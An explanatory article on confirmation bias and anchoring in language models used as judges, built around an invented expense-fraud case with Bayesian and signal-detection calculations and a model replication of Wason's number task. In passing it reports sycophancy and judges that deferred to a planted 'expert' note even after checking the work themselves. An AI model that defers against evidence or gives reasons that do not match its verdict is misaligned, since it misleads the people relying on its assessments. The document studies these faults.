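# Confirmation bias and anchoring in language model judgements, and how well prompts correct them

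## Language models as assessors, and two biases first studied in people

Confirmation bias and anchoring are errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. Researchers now measure them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion already held or suggested by somebody else. Anchoring means letting a number or an earlier judgement influence a later judgement. Both have become practical problems because companies, schools and laboratories now use language models as assessors. A model may grade an essay, review code, choose the better of two answers from other models, or read a case file and recommend a decision.

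A model in that role is an LLM judge. Its prompt, the whole text it receives before it starts to answer, usually opens with instructions (what to decide, on what scale, in what form), followed by the case material and any notes that earlier readers left in it. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next from everything that came before, including the entire prompt. This procedure has no built-in way to separate evidence, such as a receipt, from a rumour about it. If the output treats them differently, the model has picked up the difference from the wording. The model then writes a verdict with reasons, and often the reasons come first, in a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought). The verdict may not have come from those reasons. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) found that a model's leaning before it reasoned skewed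 both the reasons it wrote and how it used them.

Suppose an accounts department asks an LLM judge whether a contractor's expense file is honest or fraudulent. The file contains a month of receipts from a job abroad. One taxi receipt is missing. Two restaurant bills have the same date, and a letter from the client explains that the contractor hosted two groups that evening. The top of the file is marked "flagged as fraudulent by a previous reviewer", with no name or reasons given. This line is a cue, meaning information in the prompt that suggests a verdict without being direct evidence for it. A human auditor might ignore it, or might let it affect how they interpret every receipt.

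### Confirmation bias in people

Francis Bacon described confirmation bias in 1620, when he complained that the mind, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. In the standard modern review, *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) writes that the term usually means "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". A prosecutor who presents only the incriminating facts does so on purpose, whereas a biased reasoner builds the same one-sided case while believing that the weighing is fair. The reasoner doesn't need a motive either, since Nickerson reviews experiments in which people favoured hypotheses they had no stake in. An LLM judge's lack of a motive therefore doesn't show that it is free of the bias.

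Nickerson's definition covers selective search for evidence and selective weighing of it, which can occur separately. The classic demonstration of selective search is Peter Wason's number task of 1960, in which people tested a guessed rule mainly with examples that fitted it. A reviewer of the expense file would be searching selectively if they phoned the taxi company about the missing receipt but never phoned the client about the dinners. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, question whether a preference for tests likely to come out positive should be called a general bias. In language models, selective search arises mostly when the judge is agentic and has tools for gathering evidence itself, because a judge that receives the whole file in one prompt has little left to search for.

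Selective weighing concerns evidence already on the table. Nickerson explains much of it through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | fraud) / P(observation | no fraud)

Suppose 30% of fraudulent files lack a receipt, and so do 25% of honest ones. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, so a missing receipt is only weak evidence of fraud. People often consider only the numerator. They note that fraudulent files sometimes lack receipts and count the missing receipt against the contractor, without asking how often honest files lack one too. Nickerson also describes a cruder pattern, in which people try to discredit or explain away evidence against their view. In the expense file, a reviewer who suspects the contractor might decide that the client's letter could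 easily be a forgery, but never consider whether the anonymous note could be one too.

### Anchoring and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then made their estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received 10 and 45% in the group that received 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

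An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted the result upward too little. An LLM judge that writes a provisional score early in its reasoning trace also gives itself a starting point, but experiments are needed to show whether it then stays too close to that score.

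To compare anchoring across questions one needs a measure of its size. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, supplied one, the anchoring index, and Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, give its formula:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means that the two groups gave the same median answer, so the anchors made no difference. An index of 1 means that the median answers were as far apart as the anchors. The same index can be calculated for the expense file if a number replaces the note. For example, one copy could say "previous reviewer's risk score: 85 out of 100" and a second copy could give the score as 15. If the judge's own median scores are 62 and 41, the index is 21/70 = 0.30.

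Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean anchoring index of 0.49 across their questions. Yasseri and Reher found 0.61 among players of a mobile forecasting game, but their anchors were mostly true and relevant facts, such as a share's high or low price the week before. Some of that 0.61 must come from players sensibly using a hint. A high index therefore shows that the anchor strongly influenced people's answers, but not whether they were wrong to use it.

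The index also compares two anchored groups, so it does not show what people would have estimated without an anchor. For that reason, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a separate group estimate each quantity without one. Both anchors shifted estimates of the length of the Mississippi. The median was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after a low anchor and 1,500 after a high one, according to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

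Anchoring has replicated for ordinary estimates, unlike many famous findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 Americans, includes a version of the African countries question in which people estimate a count, with anchors of 65 and 12 and no wheel. The mean answers were 48 and 26 in the first round, and 51 and 32 in the second. These give an index of about 0.41 and then 0.35, close to the 1974 figure, though they are based on means and the original used medians.

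The evidence for anchoring is weaker when the number is obviously random. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis and Offerman, 2020) found that a random anchor had no effect on the value people put on a good, and the LessWrong essay lists another failed replication that also used dice. This hardly matters for case files, because a previous reviewer's score looks relevant and so resembles the anchors that replicate well.

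The cause of anchoring is less certain than its existence. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. If so, people with less time should end up nearer the anchor, but Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. It is safer to define anchoring as a pull towards the anchor, whatever the cause, especially in language models.

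### Sycophancy, position bias and social prejudice

Other errors, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user), can produce the same wrong verdict on the expense file. A test for sycophancy would remove the note and have the manager who submits the file write "I'm certain this contractor is cheating us", so that the suspicion comes from the person who will read the answer. Published work does not always distinguish sycophancy from confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) applies the term to a chatbot that goes along with a user's premise, and *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines it as amplifying the framing or presuppositions of a user's prompt. Both definitions would cover the manager's message. A narrower definition that excludes sycophancy is more helpful to anyone looking for a remedy, because telling a model not to flatter the user would not obviously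 affect how it treats a note the user did not write.

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order. For example, if a judge is asked which of two contractors' files is more likely to be fraudulent, and it picks the file shown first even after the two are swapped, its choice depends on the order. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, test for this bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that the choice depended on the order in 30%, 56% and 66% of comparisons for three models released in 2024.

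One can test for social prejudice by changing only the contractor's name, so that it suggests a different ethnic background, and leaving every receipt as it is. If the verdict changes with the name, it rests on a stereotype about a group, not on a claim someone has made about this particular file. Huang and colleagues test for the same prejudice with ambiguous stories in which the correct answer is that one cannot tell, and count how often a model gives the stereotyped answer instead.

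### What the word "bias" means for a model

These terms all describe a language model's outputs, so they don't require the model to have a human mind. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* offers its definition expressly for models that "do not hold beliefs in the human sense". Huang and colleagues define a model's cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible departure from a computable correct answer. Wan and colleagues use a model's "beliefs" to mean the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers when it has to answer directly.

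Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations. These classifiers distinguished prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it with 97.8% accuracy on average. This is good evidence that the difference in wording changes the activations in a consistent way, but much weaker evidence that the change works like a suspicion in a person. The experiments on LLM judges do not depend on that similarity.

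### Running the case with and without the cue

The basic experiment uses two versions of one case that differ only in the cue. The judge assesses both, and the experimenter compares the verdicts. For the expense file, one prompt includes the reviewer's note and the other omits it. A verdict of "fraudulent" on the version with the note would, on its own, be very weak evidence that the note had an effect, since the judge might have reached the same verdict without it.

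In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such pairs covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. In one anchoring pair, the model plays a marketing manager who must choose what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second version adds a question beforehand about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two versions in separate calls so that its first answer can't act as an anchor for the second. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

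Another design includes a cue in both versions but reverses it. Sumita and colleagues told models that 80% of people preferred one of two answers, and then that 80% preferred the other. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, sided with the supposed majority both times in 52% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

Experimenters need to run each prompt many times because a language model normally draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can yield different verdicts. Suppose the judge calls the expense file fraudulent in 20 of 100 runs without the note and in 45 of 100 runs with it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten runs of each version, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the same difference could easily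 be noise. Experimenters can also turn the randomness down, as Huang and colleagues did, and test more cases instead of repeating each one as often. They need many cases anyway, because even a thousand runs of one contractor's file only show how the model judges that file. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) is a large-scale example, with 45 models and more than 2.8 million responses to systematically varied prompts.

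If the verdicts on the two versions differ, the note influenced the verdict. Whether it should have depends on how reliable the previous reviewer's opinion was.

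## When relying on an earlier opinion is a mistake

Suppose the LLM judge passes the contractor's expense file when it sees only the receipts and the client's letter, and calls the file fraudulent once the reviewer's note sits on top. Research on LLM judges usually counts this as bias. The argument has three premises:

1. The note carries no information about whether this contractor cheated.
2. The judge has better evidence than the note, because it has the receipts.
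3. The verdict moves anyway.

If all these conditions hold, the judge has made a mistake. An experimenter can make the note uninformative by attaching notes at random. In an accounts department, a reviewer's note usually carries some information, since few firms would keep paying reviewers whose flags were no better than chance. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence, so a model that changes its answer after reading one may be updating correctly.

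### What the note is worth

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the update. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a file is equally likely to be fraudulent or honest, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 1. A reviewer who judges 80% of each kind correctly will flag 80% of fraudulent files and 20% of honest ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which raises the odds of fraud to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

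If the receipts are 99 times as likely when the claims are honest, they reduce the odds of fraud to 4 × 1/99 = 4/99, or about a 4% chance, compared with 1% without the note. The verdict should still be "honest", even with the note given its full weight. But if the receipts are only twice as likely when the claims are honest, the odds of fraud are 4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, compared with 33% without the note. A judge that picks the more likely answer should change its verdict in this case, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the judge made a mistake.

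It matters that the reviewer is right 80% of the time on both fraudulent and honest files. Someone who flags every file is right about all the fraudulent ones, but their flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of fraud. Even odds are also a generous starting point. If one file in ten is fraudulent, a flag from the 80% reviewer raises the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 4:9, a 31% chance, so most of the contractors they flag are honest.

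This creates a problem for experiments that invent the note. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked agentic judges whether an AI agent had completed its task, then asked again with a note attributed to a confident domain expert. The note always contradicted the judge's own earlier verdict. Since the four judges had been right on 70.5% to 76.3% of items, the "expert" was wrong on roughly three quarters of them, and nothing in the prompt disclosed this. A judge that assumed experts are usually right made a reasonable inference from a false premise. (Some of the judges did much worse than that, and deferred after confirming with their own tools that the work was correct.)

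Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose a fairer standard, which judges an update by the support available when the model answers rather than by whether the answer turns out to be correct, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a baseless accusation is sometimes true. They also told four models what percentage of earlier questions a source had got right, and varied that percentage. The models adopted the source's suggested answers more often as the percentage rose, although all of those answers were wrong.

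So models respond to reliability in the right direction, but not always by the right amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and stated in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. An ideal observer's odds that a text is AI-generated would be 16 times higher at 80% than at 20%. Six base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) multiplied the odds by only 1.2 to 4. After that training, five of the six overshot, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. The exact factors are not very informative, because the size of the overshoot depended heavily on the wording and the trained models gave more extreme odds in general. But they do show that a model can correctly treat a statement as relevant and still give it far too much weight.

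When nobody knows the correct weight, Atwell and colleagues ask the model how likely the outcome was beforehand, and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the final probability these numbers imply, and compare it with the one the model gave. This method needs no correct answer, which makes it useful for case files. But it tests only consistency, so a model could pass even if its assumptions about reviewers were absurd.

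### Unknown reviewers and shared receipts

The note on the expense file is unsigned, so the judge has to average over its possible writers. If the writer is equally likely to be the 80% reviewer or someone who flags half of all files at random, a fraudulent file gets a flag with probability (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65, and an honest one with probability (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.86. The receipts are twice as likely if the claims are honest, so the odds of fraud are 0.93 to 1, or 48%, and the verdict is narrowly "honest" again. Two careful judges who differ only in their guess about the writer could reach opposite verdicts on this file, and it would be hard to call either biased.

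The calculations so far also assume that the reviewer's errors have nothing to do with the receipts. If the reviewer had only the same receipts to go on, that is false. The full rule is:

odds after both = odds before × P(receipts | fraud) / P(receipts | no fraud) × P(flag | fraud, receipts) / P(flag | no fraud, receipts)

The last ratio measures how much the flag adds once the judge has the receipts. If the reviewer relied only on the receipts, then given those receipts the flag is equally likely whether or not the contractor cheated, and the ratio is 1. The receipts, which were twice as likely if the contractor was honest, then leave the odds of fraud at 1 to 2, a 33% chance. A judge that multiplies by 4 anyway gets 67%, because it counts the receipts twice, once directly and once through the reviewer's reading of them. The reviewer's opinion still has a little value, because the judge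 may have misread a bill and a competent second reading helps check for that, but it is much weaker than independent evidence.

The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* opens with a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. The listener sensibly puts the geologist's claim at 90% and the boy's at 10%. When a speaker gives the whole argument, the listener can assess that instead, and the speaker's standing adds little. A judge that sees only "flagged as fraudulent" has to rely on the standing of an anonymous reviewer. A reason such as "the restaurant closed in March" would give the judge something to check.

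Overlap is often partial. Three notes on the file might come from three people who read different parts of it, or from one person whose remark two colleagues copied. For estimates with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula:

number of independent reports that k reports are worth = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. Three reports count as three independent reports when ρ is 0, as one and a half when it is 0.5, and as one when it is 1.

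Telling the judge to count each source once discards evidence unless the reports from each source are copies. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction with made-up cases in which two sources gave three reports each and every report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the correct probability could be computed. When reports that shared a source label erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse on those cases, but improved by about as much when the reports were exact copies. Even at a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent ones.

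### Whether the judge has better evidence

The argument for bias also assumes that the judge's own reading of the case is better than the note, which may be false. The reviewer might have phoned the restaurant, and the judge might be poor at reading receipts. If a judge simply deferred to a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, its accuracy would rise if it was right 60% of the time on its own, and fall if it was right 95% of the time. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in ten million trials with twelve models: identical outside evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. To claim that the judge's own reading was better, an experimenter therefore has to measure how well the judge does without the note.

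The harm also depends on which mistakes the reviewer makes. If the judge and the reviewer both tend to treat two dinners on one date as a sign of fraud, the reviewer's notes will tend to be wrong in cases the judge was already likely to get wrong. Kawada and Kellis found that such shared errors hurt performance more than equally frequent random ones, so we can't predict how much harm the notes will do from the reviewer's accuracy alone.

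Their most useful measurement is how much weight a model's earlier leaning keeps after outside evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule it keeps its full weight, which is 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. Purely as an illustration, we can apply a weight of 0.4 to the expense file with the strong receipts. Before the reviewer's note, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Raised to the power 0.4, they become about 1 to 6.3. Multiplying by 4 for the note gives 4 to 6.3, a 39% chance of fraud, where the correct figure is 4%. The error comes from discounting the receipts, since the note gets the correct weight.

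On logic problems, where a proposed answer either satisfies the constraints or does not, Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, but then adopted the same answer in 93% to 100% of cases when solving the problem. A reliable source can't justify this, because an answer that violates a constraint is wrong whoever proposed it. The case for calling the behaviour a mistake is strongest in tasks like this one and weaker for ambiguous files.

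### Cue invariance and its limits

A simpler standard avoids all this arithmetic by requiring that the cue make no difference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call it cue invariance:

P(verdict | evidence, cue) = P(verdict | evidence)

The probability of each verdict must stay the same when the only change is to a cue that isn't evidence. The measurable features of the judge's explanations should not, on average, drift towards the cue either. The paper that sets these requirements tested judges of summaries with no label (Blind), a true label (Truth), a reversed label (Flip), an official-looking but empty badge (Placebo), and a reversed label that was later corrected (Reveal-After). For the expense file, a placebo might be "processed by Finance Desk 4". If that line changes the verdict as much as the accusation does, the judge is probably reacting to the presence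 of a note rather than its content.

Cue invariance is the right standard when the note adds nothing to the file, either because somebody assigned it at random or because it only restates the receipts. It can also be right when the note is informative. If the head of accounts will weigh the judge's verdict alongside the reviewer's flag, and the judge has already used the flag, it counts twice. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* has a similar rule for human examiners, who should rely solely on task-relevant information. A confession may be excellent evidence of guilt, but it does not change the ridges in a fingerprint, and the court will hear about it separately.

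Requiring cue invariance is too strict when the judge makes the final decision and the reviewer's accuracy is known. If an independent reviewer who is right 80% of the time calls the file with weak receipts fraudulent, the correct probability of fraud is 67%. A cue-invariant judge ignores the reviewer and calls such files honest, which is wrong for about two thirds of them.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a mere cue, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do that. The client's letter could be evidence or another interested party's opinion. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) found in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* that even forensic analysts with long professional experience disagree about which information is relevant to their task.

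In another respect, cue invariance is a weak requirement, because a judge that calls every file fraudulent satisfies it. The equation has to hold for each file, so a judge can violate it even when its averages barely change. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code while varying who had supposedly written it. The share of flawed functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught differed by less than one percentage point between code attributed to a senior security engineer and code attributed to a junior developer. However, 12 verdicts had changed in one direction and 15 in the other.

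### Threshold shifts and lost discrimination

A note can change verdicts in two ways. It might make the judge more likely to call any file fraudulent, which is a threshold shift, or worse at telling fraudulent files from honest ones, which is a loss of discrimination. The table shows invented results for 100 fraudulent and 100 honest files.

| Condition | Fraudulent files flagged | Honest files flagged | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d′ | c |
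|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Note causes a threshold shift | 93 | 42 | 151 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Note reduces discrimination | 76 | 25 | 151 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Threshold shift, plus a prompt urging caution | 67 | 11 | 156 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

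d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of fraudulent files the judge flags, FA is the share of honest files it flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the judge flags readily.

The two damaged judges have the same number of correct verdicts, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but they need different remedies. The judge with the shifted threshold still separates honest from fraudulent files as well as before and only needs a higher threshold for accusation, while the other has lost information. The last row shows that a debiasing prompt can look better than it is when tested only on honest files. False accusations fall from 42 to 11, but the judge misses 33 fraudulent files instead of 7 and separates the two kinds of file no better than before.

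Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a real case nearly as lopsided. They asked five models to accept or reject another model's recommendations, and varied the amount of detail about the checks supposedly behind each one. The judges caught over 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail, but as detail increased, the most susceptible judge's rejections of *correct* recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. A test containing only flawed work would have given that judge an almost perfect score. The added detail always supported the recommendation, so a cue can shift a judge's threshold in the opposite direction to what its wording suggests.

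Shahriar and colleagues report the most striking evidence that cues mainly shift thresholds. They tested eight models with several kinds of context, including an earlier "safe" or "vulnerable" verdict. Each rise of one percentage point in flawed functions caught came with a rise of 0.994 points in sound functions wrongly flagged. However, these models could barely tell flawed functions from sound ones, so the two rates had to move together. Half the functions in the set were flawed, so flagging at random would give a precision (the share of flagged functions that really were flawed) of 0.50, and the models' precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. The result is therefore weaker evidence about judges that can do the task.

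A threshold shift also doesn't prove that the judge was irrational. A perfect Bayesian who believed the reviewer would also need less further evidence to call a flagged file fraudulent. If an experimenter put the same flag on honest and fraudulent files, the Bayesian would call more of both fraudulent. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a warning should prompt closer inspection, and that closer inspection of sound code would find nothing wrong. Their argument shows that the models didn't inspect the code better, but not that they should have ignored the warning. The reasons the models gave are stronger evidence against them. Crediting the senior engineer made GPT 5.2 newly flag nine functions that did contain a flaw, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two and was clearly wrong about it in five.

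### Why both kinds of flip matter

A harmful flip is a verdict that is correct without the cue and wrong with it, and a helpful flip is the reverse. Overall accuracy can hide both because they offset each other. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones on about 980 items, so its accuracy barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 made 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%.

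Counting only the harmful flips is just as misleading, because a prompt that makes the judge ignore all notes will always look good. When Brown and colleagues added a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews, Sonnet's harmful flips fell from 18% to 5% of initially correct verdicts, and its helpful flips fell from 30% to 12% of initially wrong verdicts. Whether the instruction helps overall depends on who writes the notes. The table applies these rates to 2,000 hypothetical expense files, of which the judge alone gets 1,500 right. In the first pair of rows, the note contradicts the judge on every file, as in the experiment. In the second pair, the notes come from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the judge's.

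| Notes | Instruction | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the judge | No | 270 | 150 | −120 |
| Always contradict the judge | Yes | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| From the 80% reviewer | No | 54 | 120 | +66 |
| From the 80% reviewer | Yes | 15 | 48 | +33 |

The instruction prevents most of the damage from the contradictory notes, but it also halves the benefit of the good reviewer's notes. This calculation assumes that the flip rates would carry over to real notes, which nobody has shown. Whatever the exact rates, the notes hurt in one case and help in the other because the good reviewer is right more often than the judge.

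Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer only 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it would look far safer in a test for sycophancy. But Opus also followed sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, on questions where half of the suggestions were correct. When the researchers added prompts telling a model not to defer to the user, it also followed these sources less, although the prompts had not mentioned them.

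Not all helpful flips are worth keeping, either. Brown and colleagues classified theirs by comparing what the judge did with and without the note. In 33%, the note prompted a decisive check that the judge had skipped without it, and in 38% the judge reconsidered evidence it already had. In the other 29%, the judge simply deferred to a note that happened to be right, and would have made a harmful flip if the note had been wrong.

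## Searching for evidence that confirms a guess

An agentic judge chooses which checks to run, so it can go wrong before it weighs any evidence. If it suspects the contractor in the expense file and looks only for more signs of fraud, it may find many without ever running a check that could clear the contractor.

### Wason's number task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only once they felt highly confident. The rule was "numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 suggests.

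Only six of the 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the task with language models, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule.

One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, which was wrong. The student then tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15, then 2, 25, 48, all of which fitted Wason's rule. The student next announced that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two. This is the rejected rule in different words, because b is halfway between a and c exactly when c = b + (b − a). All three tests fitted the rejected rule, so they could not help the student see why it was wrong.

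In a more successful search, the student might guess "increasing by two", test 6, 8, 10 and hear yes. They then try 2, 4, 7, which does not fit the guess, and hear yes again, so the guess must be wrong. They try 3, 50, 51 and hear yes, then 6, 4, 2 and hear no, and announce "increasing numbers". If the student had tried 6, 4, 2 while still guessing "increasing by two", the no would have taught them little, because they would have expected it under that guess too. As Wason points out, the student can eliminate a guess that is too narrow only by getting a yes to a triple that does not fit it.

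Wason calculated the ratio of tests that conflicted with a student's current guess to tests that fitted it. The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 ran no tests that conflicted with their guess. The successful students also ran more tests before answering, 8 on average compared with fewer than 4, so some of their advantage may have come from patience.

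### The same task with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues ran the task on eight models from 2024 and 2025. They ran three of these (Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B) both with and without a reasoning trace, for eleven settings in total. They replaced Wason's single rule with 16 hidden rules in four groups of four, and started each episode with a triple that fitted all four rules in a group. For example, −27, 8, 27 fits "all cubes", "exactly two odd numbers", "decreasing gaps" and "at least one odd number", so the triple alone doesn't determine which rule applies. Each group had five starting triples, and each triple was paired with each of the group's four rules, giving 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 test episodes.

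In each episode the model alternated between stating its current guess and proposing a triple, for up to 45 turns. It heard yes or no about its triples but nothing about its guesses. An episode counted as a success if the model stated the right rule at any point. The measure of confirmation bias follows Wason:

I:C ratio = total incompatible tests / total compatible tests

Both totals cover all 80 episodes and count the tests in each episode up to the first correct guess, or all the tests if the model never guesses correctly. To classify the tests, the researchers had another model turn each guess into a short program, then ran the proposed triple through it. The classifications matched a human check in 197 of 200 cases.

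Without any special prompt, the ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every setting favoured compatible tests. A ratio of 0.14 means about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and settings with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

### Two prompts for better tests

The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. Think-in-Opposites gives the model a procedure to follow before each test:

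1. Look at the example and pick one feature it has.
2. Imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect.
3. Test it. If the triple still fits the hidden rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. If it doesn't, the feature might be crucial.

Suppose the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all even". A model might guess that the last two numbers must be equal. Left to itself, it might test 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, hear yes both times and keep its guess. With the prompt, it would try a triple whose last two numbers differ, such as 2, 4, 6. The answer is yes, so equality doesn't matter. It could then guess "all even" and try 3, 4, 6, and the no would suggest that evenness does matter. (A similar prompt for verdicts on people usually yields only an opposing argument, with nobody to answer yes or no.)

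Dual-Goal changes the task. The model has to find two rules, one for triples labelled DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for triples labelled MED, which don't. On each guessing turn it states both rules, and after each test it is told "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. The model can keep looking for confirmation. If it guesses that DAX means "all even", looking for an example of MED leads it to test a triple with an odd number, which could refute its DAX rule. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which people given this version ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail than people given the standard version, but solved the task much more often, because they looked for positive examples of both rules.

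The table shows how often the models found the rule, with I:C ratios in brackets for Qwen3-32B.

| Setting | No special prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six settings with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Mean of five settings without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |

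Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise in mean success from 42% to 56%, which is the average for the two prompts in the six settings with reasoning. In the other five settings, Think-in-Opposites helped a little, Dual-Goal did harm, and neither changed the ratio by a statistically significant amount.

Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10% with the Dual-Goal prompt. Without a special prompt, the model found the rule in 26 of 80 episodes, 18 of them at its first guess and eight after testing. With Dual-Goal it found the rule in eight episodes, all at the first guess. In the other 72 it ran 45 tests each, more than 3,000 in total, and never found the rule. The prompt therefore made the model's first guesses worse as well as its later search. This is probably because a model without a reasoning trace has to write its answer straight away. Its replies under Dual-Goal averaged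 15 tokens (word fragments), compared with almost 1,500 when reasoning was on, which is too short to work out two rules and compare them with earlier results.

### Why reasoning helped without raising the ratio

When the researchers turned reasoning on in three Qwen3 models, success rose from 6% to 21% for the 8B model, from 23% to 34% for the 14B model and from 33% to 41% for the 32B model. But their ratios fell, from 0.35 to 0.15, from 0.72 to 0.19 and from 0.50 to 0.14 respectively. If confirmation bias were the main obstacle, one would expect reasoning to help by making models test their guesses more severely, which would raise the ratios.

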